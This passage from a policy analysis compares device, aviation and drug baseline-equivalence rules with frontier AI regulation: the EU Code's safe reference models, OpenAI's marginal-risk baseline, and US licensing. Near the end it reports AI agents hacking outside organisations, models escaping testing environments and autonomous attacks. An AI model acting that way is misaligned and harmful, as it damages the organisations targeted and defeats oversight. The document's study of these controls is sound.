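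Shapiro, a device lawyer, rejects that conclusion. He considers the comparison a sound way to judge moderate-risk devices and doubts that the FDA could manage the alternatives. In fiscal year 2013, the FDA cleared 2,895 devices through 510(k) and granted 44 premarket approvals. Congress originally expected the agency to write performance standards for Class II devices, but it issued very few, and it took 14 years just to classify the devices already on sale in 1976.

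Shapiro's point about capacity is persuasive, and the recall figures for premarket approval also make it doubtful that sending every device through that stricter route would be worthwhile. He is also right that metal-on-metal hips are an awkward example, because Congress had meant high-risk devices like these to move to premarket approval long before the ASR. But that argument doesn't apply to surgical mesh, which was in Class II, the group he considers best suited to the comparison.

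A narrower remedy is to remove a device type from the 510(k) route when its record shows that comparison with earlier devices isn't keeping patients safe. The FDA did this in 2016, when it moved transvaginal mesh to Class III. This avoids overloading the agency, but it happens only after patients have been harmed. Abolishing the whole route would require Congress to change the law, which it has not done.

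### Choosing better predicates

The FDA has tried to steer companies towards better predicates without changing the law. In September 2023 it published a draft, FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), which recommends choosing a predicate that:

- went through review with well-established test methods
- performs at least as safely and as well as expected in use
- has no unresolved safety problems linked to its design or use
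- has had no recall linked to its design

The recommendations are not binding, and more than three years later there is little sign of a final version. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the document on its "Under Construction" list, along with planned guidance on clinical data and on evidence for implants. The agency keeps two other lists for guidance it intends to publish within the year. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the priorities for fiscal year 2027 included AI and surgical robots.

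Even if companies followed the draft, it would miss some of the worst cases. When a recent mesh had a recalled ancestor, that ancestor was on average three generations back, so a company that checked only its own predicate would often find nothing wrong. The check would also miss any recall that happened after the new device went on sale.

Tracing the problem forwards would be more useful. When a design flaw leads to a recall, the FDA could ask the manufacturers of all descendant devices whether theirs have the same flaw. Henry similarly advised manufacturers to monitor their predicates, and the devices those came from, after their own products go on sale. Everhart wanted companies that cite a recalled predicate to explain why their device does not share the problem. Such an explanation would make use of the recall without assuming that every descendant is defective.

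### Expiry dates for baselines

An expiry date is simple to enforce and would stop companies from citing very old products. In 2018 the FDA considered a mild version. To encourage companies to choose newer predicates, it would publish the names of newly cleared devices that relied on older ones, starting with predicates more than ten years old.

The agency dropped the focus on age after public comments. An older implant may have years of evidence that a newer one lacks, whereas recent software is more likely to have modern security features. Everhart's results support caution about newer predicates for implants and other long-lived devices, since newer predicates were associated with more recalls, perhaps because their faults were not yet known.

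Expiry dates would also do little to prevent long chains. In Zargar and Carr's study, the predicates cited for meshes were about four and a half years old on average, well within a ten-year limit, yet most of the meshes traced back to products from before 1976. A shorter limit could add links to the chain, because each company would have to cite a more recent descendant of the same design.

A better test is whether the regulator would approve the baseline today, as the EU's railway rules require. This would exclude an outdated design of any age but allow an old one that is still acceptable. NHTSA's renewable exemptions show another use for a time limit, since each renewal lets the agency check the approval against what it has since learned.

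### Performance criteria instead of predicates

A written performance level cannot drift from one product to the next. The FDA has created a version of 510(k) for this purpose, the Safety and Performance Based Pathway. Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* describes how companies can use agreed standards instead of comparing a product directly with a predicate, and notes that the FDA went ahead with it despite industry opposition.

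This works best for well-understood products, where experts agree on what to measure and what result is good enough. Even precise criteria can miss a hazard. For example, a pelvic mesh could have met every target for tension and pressure and then failed under repeated strain, which the 1999 guidance did not cover. If nobody updates the criteria as products improve, they also become another fixed baseline. The FDA's difficulty in writing standards for Class II devices suggests that regular updates would be hard to sustain.

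### Reviewing accumulated changes

The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed that the FAA and other regulators revise the changed product rule for aircraft so that they consider every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews. It also proposed that they set criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements. The manufacturer would then have to change the design or apply for a new certificate.

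The Special Committee preferred to keep the existing certification system and improve the guidance. It wanted the FAA to examine how changes affect other systems, and to warn applicants about carrying old assumptions into a system they have adapted several times. It pointed out that amended certificates let airlines replace ageing aircraft with safer versions sooner than if every improvement needed a new type certificate.

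Both groups thought regulators should look at changes together, and this matters more than the kind of certificate they issue. A regulator could require a full assessment once the changes since the last one pass some threshold. The threshold would ideally depend on whether a change affects something that earlier safety arguments relied on, such as how quickly a pilot will recognise a fault. The number of changes would be a poor trigger, since one change to flight control software can matter more than fifty new cabin fittings.

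In December 2020, Congress passed a law ordering wide reforms of aircraft certification. The law paid particular attention to how the FAA reviews changes to airliners over time, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). The FAA still uses amended certificates. It approved another version, the MAX-7, this way on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). The FAA required updated flight control software, a better crew alerting system and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. An amended certificate can therefore lead to real improvements when the regulator insists on them.

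### A fixed anchor

The most direct protection against biocreep is to compare every new product with the same starting point. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends that trials set their margins partly from the original tests of the reference drug against a placebo. A new drug would then have to preserve enough of that original benefit, however many drugs had come in between.

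The table uses an invented baseline of 4 injuries per million uses and a margin of 10 per cent. The last column assumes that typical products become 5 per cent safer with each generation.

| Generation | Highest rate allowed, compared with the previous product | Highest rate allowed, compared with the original | Rate for a typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
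| 5 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

The anchor stops the allowed rate from rising, but by the tenth generation it still admits a product 1.8 times as risky as a typical one. A regulator can prevent this by lowering the anchor as the field improves and never raising it. The regulator should base each new anchor on pooled results from many products, because the best single result is partly luck, and a standard based on it would soon be too strict for even a good product to meet.

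A direct comparison with the original also gives stronger evidence than a chain of comparisons. Suppose ten successive trials each find that the new product and its predecessor have identical rates, and each trial is just large enough for 80 per cent power with a 10 per cent margin. Because uncertainty accumulates across the trials, together they rule out only a total loss above about 22 per cent. A single trial of the same size against the original, with the same result, would rule out a loss above about 6.5 per cent.

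An anchor is valid only for the use and the harms that the original data covered. Data on hernia mesh could not have provided an anchor for mesh used in the pelvic floor, so a regulator would need new evidence whenever a product moved to a new use. The anchor must also be acceptable. A fixed comparison with the metal-on-metal hips of the early 1970s would have allowed new hips to fail at the same high rate indefinitely.

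Comparing a new product with the original can be difficult in practice because the original may no longer be available. Surgeons can't ethically implant a discontinued hip just to provide a control group, and a drug may not have the same effect in today's patients as it did in an old trial. A long-running register like Australia's helps by recording the same outcome for every implant, old and new. A software developer can keep an exact copy of the original and run it and the new version on the same tests, if the original still works and the tests still cover what people use the new version for.

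## Equivalence rules that already apply to frontier AI models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows a developer to skip some safety work on a new model if it is no more dangerous than an older one that counts as safe. A looser comparison is based only on a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to those that already exist. The Code's security rules and OpenAI's safety framework both use this comparison.

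The Code is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most advanced models. When the Code was published, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the category covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among its examples.

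### The full risk process

Before it puts a model on the market, a company that has signed the chapter must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers
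- loss of human control over the model

The company's staff and independent evaluators both test the model. The company then describes the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so completing the process does not mean that a regulator has found the model safe.

### What counts as a safe reference model

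Appendix 2 of the chapter calls the baseline a safe reference model. A model can be a safe reference for one risk and not for another. For each risk, it must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full process, its risks were judged acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The developer has enough insight into its architecture, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
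- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know their own models well enough. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has everything needed to run the full process on that model, including its parameters (the numbers that training produces, which amount to a copy of the model). Most reference models will therefore be the developer's own. A medical device company has a wider choice because it can cite a competitor's product as its predicate.

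### How a new model qualifies

A new model is a "similarly safe or safer model" for a given risk if it passes three tests:

1. **Scenarios.** After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. **Scores.** On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
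3. **Differences.** The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

High scores count against the new model because these benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability if it does not materially increase the risk.

The margin allowed to the new model is close to zero. The Code makes the test stricter by also requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error and gaps in the developer's knowledge. The developer therefore needs either a new model that scores clearly lower or a benchmark with very many questions.

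In this invented example, a developer has put its flagship model through the full process and wants to release a cheaper version. The scores are the percentage of difficult tasks each model completes.

| Risk | Flagship's score | Cheaper model's score | Known differences | Similarly safe or safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 48 | 41 | None that matter | Yes |
| Cyber-attacks | 35 | 36 | Only the cheaper model can run programs on a user's computer | No |

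The one-point gap on cyber-attacks might be within the margin of error, but the new ability to run programs could make an attack much easier. The developer can skip the external evaluation for biological weapons, but not for cyber-attacks. As in the EU's railway rules, a strength on one hazard does not make up for a weakness on another.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks can support compliance with the EU rules, explains why scores alone are not enough. Some risks arise from how the model, its interface and its users interact, rather than from the model alone. A benchmark run in the developer's laboratory may miss these risks, so the test of known differences requires the developer to look for them.

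#### Weak points in the three tests

Whether a scenario is "materially different" depends on how generally the developer describes it. The description "a novice gets help making a known pathogen" fits both a model that only reads text and one that can watch through a camera and correct the novice's laboratory technique. A more specific description would distinguish the two models. FDA reviewers face the same problem when they decide whether a new technology raises different questions of safety.

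Only the scores test requires the developer to produce a measurement. The other two depend largely on what the developer foresees or knows, so a company that searches less thoroughly for risks may pass more easily. The Code limits this advantage by requiring a structured search for risks and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But missing evidence counts against the applicant more clearly in the three US regimes.

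The scores may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later get more out of the model. But a claim of equivalence requires an upper bound on what the new model can do. Even if the developer tests both models the same way, it knows less about the new model's hidden abilities because nobody has used that model yet.

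### What the status saves

| Duty | What happens if the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model as part of the full process | Waived for that risk |
| Give external evaluators free access to the model after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Waived for that risk |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months, for the company's most capable models | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
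| Publish a summary of the Model Report, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | Waived |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where needed | Waived if all the company's models qualify |

A model qualifies separately for each risk, but the Code does not specify whether it must qualify for every risk before the company can stop publishing a summary of its Model Report. Requiring it to qualify for all of them makes more sense because the summary covers the whole model, but a developer could argue that one is enough.

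Skipping the external evaluation probably saves a company the most. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and the company also avoids having to find an evaluator and arrange secure access. How much this reduces safety depends on how good the evaluation would have been. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that external evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, and argues that better access would help them find dangerous abilities that would otherwise go undetected. Skipping a poor evaluation loses little, but it still means that only the company has tested the model before release.

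A company can also go without external evaluators if it searches early and still cannot find qualified ones. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer must still identify risks, run its own evaluations, apply suitable safeguards, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. Its Model Report must also justify the choice of reference model and explain how the new model meets each test.

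### When a reference model loses its standing

A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months either to find another safe reference model or to complete all the work it skipped for the new model.

This is stricter than the FDA's approach, under which a recalled device usually remains eligible as a predicate and the devices that relied on it keep their clearances. The Code also helps to trace a problem from one model to another. It gives a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" as an example of a reason to update a Model Report, and it defines "similar model" to include both reference models and the models that relied on them.

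Six months is a long time for a product that companies replace so often. The rule does not require the developer to withdraw the new model in the meantime, but other duties still apply. If the evidence against the reference model also shows that the new model poses an unacceptable risk, the developer must act before continuing to offer it. The six months therefore matter most when the comparison has failed but nobody knows whether the new model is dangerous.

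The developer can also respond by choosing another baseline. That is reasonable if the reference model's fault is unrelated to the new model, but it could let a developer avoid the full process by finding a substitute whose problems have not yet been discovered.

### Does the design prevent drift?

#### Chains of comparisons

Appendix 2 does not expressly forbid a developer from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next. But a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full process. A similarly safe model apparently does not qualify, because the six-month rule calls the work such a model skips "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process.

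A developer could reply that it has done everything the Code required of that model. But the wording better fits the stricter reading, under which each new model must be compared directly with one that has been through the full process. The tenth cheap version of a flagship would need to match such a model, not the ninth cheap version, so small losses of safety could not build up from one comparison to the next.

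Safety can still decline from one flagship model to the next, because the company assesses each model against its own criteria for acceptable risk and can revise those criteria. The company must send the AI Office any revised framework within five business days of confirming it, with an explanation of the changes, so the office should at least be able to see whether the criteria have loosened.

The full process is also a weaker check than the FDA's De Novo route, because the AI Office needs only to have received the reference model's report, not to have agreed with it.

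#### Models from before July 2025

Models that were already on the market in July 2025 can serve as references without going through the full process, much as devices sold in 1976 became the first predicates without a safety review. That was a mistake for devices because an old device often sets an easy standard. The risk is different for AI, since an old model usually has weaker dangerous abilities than a new one and so sets a harder standard. As models improve, fewer of them will score low enough on those abilities to match a model from 2025.

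Some evidence also suggests that the older models were safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published three months before the Code, reported that tests of the company's most advanced models found them not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. If that was right, a new model that is no more capable in those areas should not pose such risks either. However, OpenAI was assessing its own products, and the finding covers only what the company tested.

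The case is weaker for manipulation. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. It believes monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. A developer that uses a 2025 model as its reference for manipulation may therefore be relying on a baseline that nobody had a settled way to measure. It may also struggle to find a good benchmark for the scores test.

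#### More capable models

A model that is more capable overall can still qualify under an equivalence rule for a particular risk. If a developer removes hazardous biology from the training data, for example, the new model might write better software than the reference model and still score lower on biological weapons. This is harder for cyber-attacks, because many of the skills used to find and fix software faults also help an attacker.

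A model whose dangerous abilities have clearly grown should fail the scores test, even if it has much better safeguards. The Code requires developers to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests should not lower its score.

A more capable model might wrongly qualify as equivalent if the benchmark is too easy. When the reference model already completes 98 per cent of the tasks, a much stronger model may also score 98 per cent. Requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out most such tests, and the developer must also consider any other evidence that the new model is more capable.

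The route therefore suits cheaper versions and modest updates. A new frontier model will normally need an external evaluation in every risk area where it has become more capable.

### Has any developer used the route?

There is no known public example of a developer using these equivalence rules. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe or safer models in a template framework that any company can adapt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its framework under the Code. Its chapter on risk assessment describes a set of evaluations for all the models it covers and does not mention a lighter process for models that resemble earlier ones.

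A developer could use the route without the public finding out. The justification goes into the Model Report, which the AI Office receives but the public may not see, and the status also removes the duty to publish a summary of that report. The FDA publishes summaries that name a device's predicate, and the FAA publishes its memoranda on equivalent safety. Researchers could trace the ancestry of hip implants and surgical mesh only because the FDA's records were public, and they could not do the same for AI models under the Code.

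### A voluntary code backed by legal powers

Under the Code, a developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, or its agreement that the model is similarly safe, so the Code is not a licence. The developer sends the office its Model Report by the time of release. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

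Signing is also voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names Meta and Chinese AI companies as notable absentees. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

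*Frontier AI Auditing* also says that signatories that comply with the Code have a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. But the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could follow Appendix 2 correctly and still have to defend its decision.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it can:

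- request information
- request access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a developer to reduce risks
- require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose fines

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

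The AI Office soon used these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which the Safety and Security chapter is meant to help them meet. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

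By mid-October, the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, as saying they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". External evaluation is the main duty that Appendix 2 can waive, so the office may also be interested in how companies justify skipping it. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) notes that the cases raise doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

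The office has limited capacity to check such justifications. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office could rerun a light benchmark on two models fairly quickly, but it would need much longer to find a difference that the developer had missed.

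### Comparisons in the security rules

The chapter's security rules, by contrast, list measures that protect a model from theft and tampering, such as encrypting its parameters and checking who has access to them. A company may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, but its Model Report must justify the replacement. This resembles an FAA finding of equivalent safety, with the alternative measure as the compensating factor. Each measure is listed with its objective, so nobody has to infer the objective the way FAA staff did for the flap lever.

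Another rule exempts a model from all the security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. This argument is based on marginal risk, the probability of harm with the model minus the probability without it.

Unlike a safe reference model, the downloadable model only has to exist and does not have to be safe. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore end signatories' security duties by releasing a powerful model.

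The exemption also goes further than its reasoning supports. The security duties include checking training data for tampering. A better free model makes theft less worthwhile, but it doesn't protect people who use a sabotaged model. The rule also doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, so it is unclear what happens when the downloadable model is better at programming but worse at biology.

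### Marginal risk in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI uses marginal risk to decide which dangers to track under its *Preparedness Framework*. A tracked risk must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to 2021 tools. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model at that level. OpenAI drew partly on a framework by Meta for its criteria.

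The 2021 baseline works as a fixed anchor, so the combined effect of a series of slightly more helpful models stays visible.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same 2021 baseline for its middle level of biological and chemical risk. Its lowest level is for models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", a baseline that rises as public information improves. A model that helps novices far more than 2021 tools did, but no more than information now freely available, could fit both levels. The cautious choice would be to assign it to the higher one.

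#### The clause on rivals

OpenAI also has a clause that lets it respond to what other companies do. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explains that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promises to do four things in that case:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed
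- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall danger
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

The clause is in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

#### The case for the clause

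A model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses will also refuse some questions from vaccine researchers. This is worthwhile if the refusals keep dangerous help away from attackers. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, strict refusals still frustrate researchers but prevent few attacks. Customers may also move to the less careful company, which would leave more people using the model with weaker safeguards.

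The promise of public acknowledgement is also valuable, because a company under commercial pressure might weaken its safeguards anyway, and a written clause at least commits it to explaining why. The EU's "similarly safe" route does not require public acknowledgement.

This argument depends on attackers being able to switch models easily. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, and 60 of them have the skills to use a rival's unprotected model. The other 40 would use only OpenAI's service, which blocks 95 per cent of them, so 62 attackers get help. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards so that they blocked only half of those 40, the total would rise to 80. Relaxing the safeguards would therefore increase the number of attackers who get help by 29 per cent, even though the rival has clearly changed the risk landscape. To meet its own conditions, OpenAI would need to know how many attackers are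 in each group, which is very hard to estimate.

#### The charge that it lowers the common standard

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the parts of the updated framework that critics objected to. The main worry about a clause like this is that one careless company could lower the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a comparable model that blocks 80 per cent. OpenAI could go down to 85 per cent and still be more protective. If another company then released a model that blocked 60 per cent, OpenAI could go down to 65. OpenAI would have been more careful than its rivals at every step, but the share of dangerous requests getting past its safeguards would have risen from 1 to 35 per cent.

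The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is meant to prevent this. But if OpenAI measures each increase against a world its rivals have already made more dangerous, each one may seem small. This is the same problem as baseline drift, except that the least careful competitor's behaviour sets the baseline.

Marginal risk can also make responsibility disappear. In the invented example below, attackers need only one capable model, and it doesn't matter which.

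| Models released | Attacks per year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Only company A's | 10 |
| Only company B's | 10 |
| Both | 10 |

Neither company's model adds any attacks if the other's has already been released. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, although together they have caused eight extra attacks a year. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this, because each model then counts as adding eight. But A can't use that baseline to judge whether stronger safeguards would now prevent any attacks, which is what the clause on rivals is about.

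The two baselines are therefore useful for different decisions. Under its framework, OpenAI uses the fixed baseline to classify a model as dangerous and considers rivals when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. A rival's release can reduce the safeguards the company requires, but it does not make a dangerous model count as safe.

The EU Code limits how far a signatory can use such a clause. The company must still find the risks from its own model acceptable, with a safety margin, and must explain any change to its framework to the AI Office. But the Code describes weapons risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, without setting a date for the comparison. A company could therefore still argue that a rival's model had already lowered those barriers, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

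## Whether a licence for frontier models could rest on equivalence

As of December 2026, no law in the US, the EU or the UK requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model but does not approve models beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

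China has the nearest thing to a statutory licence. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for the regulator's clearance before they launch. The test is absolute, with a 2024 technical standard setting fixed pass marks, such as refusing at least 95 per cent of a set of prohibited questions. Most of the standard concerns banned content, not catastrophic harm.

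### Approval without a licensing law

The US has something close to a licence, though no statute establishes it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

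Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Hours later Anthropic announced government approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the description fits, since OpenAI did not launch widely until officials agreed.

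Outsiders can't tell whether officials compared GPT-5.6 with an earlier model or with a fixed limit. The government finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, describes an earlier letter in which five senators complained about the standards. A developer that hasn't seen the test can't prepare an equivalence claim, or any other kind of claim, for it.

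The scheme's definition of covered models may be comparative. The Center for American Progress describes them as models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and calls this a "moving relative benchmark". If officials apply the term that way, a model could drop out of the scheme because rivals overtook it, even though it had become no less dangerous.

The administration still prefers agreements to regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, September 2026). Under that accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). State law adds duties but no approval step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois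 as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The bills in Congress

Senate negotiators worked in September on a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Three other bills have since moved ahead of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

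| Proposal | Approval before release? | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Yes | The regulator's approval, with testing by independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | No general licence, but government evaluators test each model before use | Safety standards that the government sets, and a power to block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
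| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | No | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | A court could halt a model that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat |

The first two, MONITOR and SAFE, are very new. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE sponsors published their outline in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

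Hashim and colleagues mention no route to approval in any of the three bills for a model that merely matches an earlier one. The closest provision is a clause in SAFE that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce such a bound, CAISI would have to measure each model against the one before it, but the comparison would be used to limit the pace of development, not to make approval easier.

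### The argument for carrying the method over

A case for licensing frontier models by equivalence needs five premises:

1. Somebody has accepted the risks of an existing model, which can serve as the baseline.
2. The new model's hazards are the same in kind as the baseline's.
3. Tests can measure those hazards well enough to compare the two models.
4. If the regulator wrongly approves a model, the harm is limited and the decision reversible.
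5. Use reveals faults soon enough for the regulator to act on them.

If all five conditions hold, a regulator can approve a model that matches the baseline without deciding from scratch how much risk is tolerable. Existing regimes depend on these conditions to different degrees. The FDA checks whether hazards are similar before it looks at data, while NHTSA's exemption for Zoox relies more on the agency's ability to reverse a mistake through operational authorizations.

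### An accepted baseline that keeps its meaning

Although GPT-5.6 looks like an accepted baseline because it is on the market with the government's consent, officials have published no finding on why they judged its risks tolerable or what safeguards they assumed. In that respect it resembles the medical devices on the market in 1976 that became the first predicates.

GPT-5.6's safety record is also a problem. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack only weeks before the models became available for government work in August. A later model could therefore be safer than GPT-5.6 and still do things that nobody should accept.

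A regulator could solve this by reviewing one model thoroughly and publishing its reasons. That model would then gradually become outdated, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best available evidence on how quickly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate of improvement on a benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

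Suppose a reviewed model stayed a useful comparison for 24 months at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, it would stay useful for less than 13 months, with the interval giving a range of about 9 to 16. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even at 1.4, however, the model would stay useful for only about 17 months.

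As a reference model ages, the standard it sets can become stricter or laxer, depending on what the regulator compares. If the regulator compares dangerous abilities, the standard becomes stricter, as with the EU's reference models from 2025, and this strictness is inconvenient but safe. The standard becomes laxer if the regulator compares behaviour, such as staying within instructions, because the rest of the field improves while the reference model stays the same.

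More worryingly, a marginal-risk standard loosens over time, because its baseline is whatever people can already get. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months in its tests, and its later comparisons show a narrower gap. If this pattern continued, a regulator using downloadable models as the baseline would, within a year, accept a level of danger that it might refuse today. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in cyber ability.

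### The same hazard or a new one

Those jumps are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the argument. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, without human help and by routes the designers had not planted.

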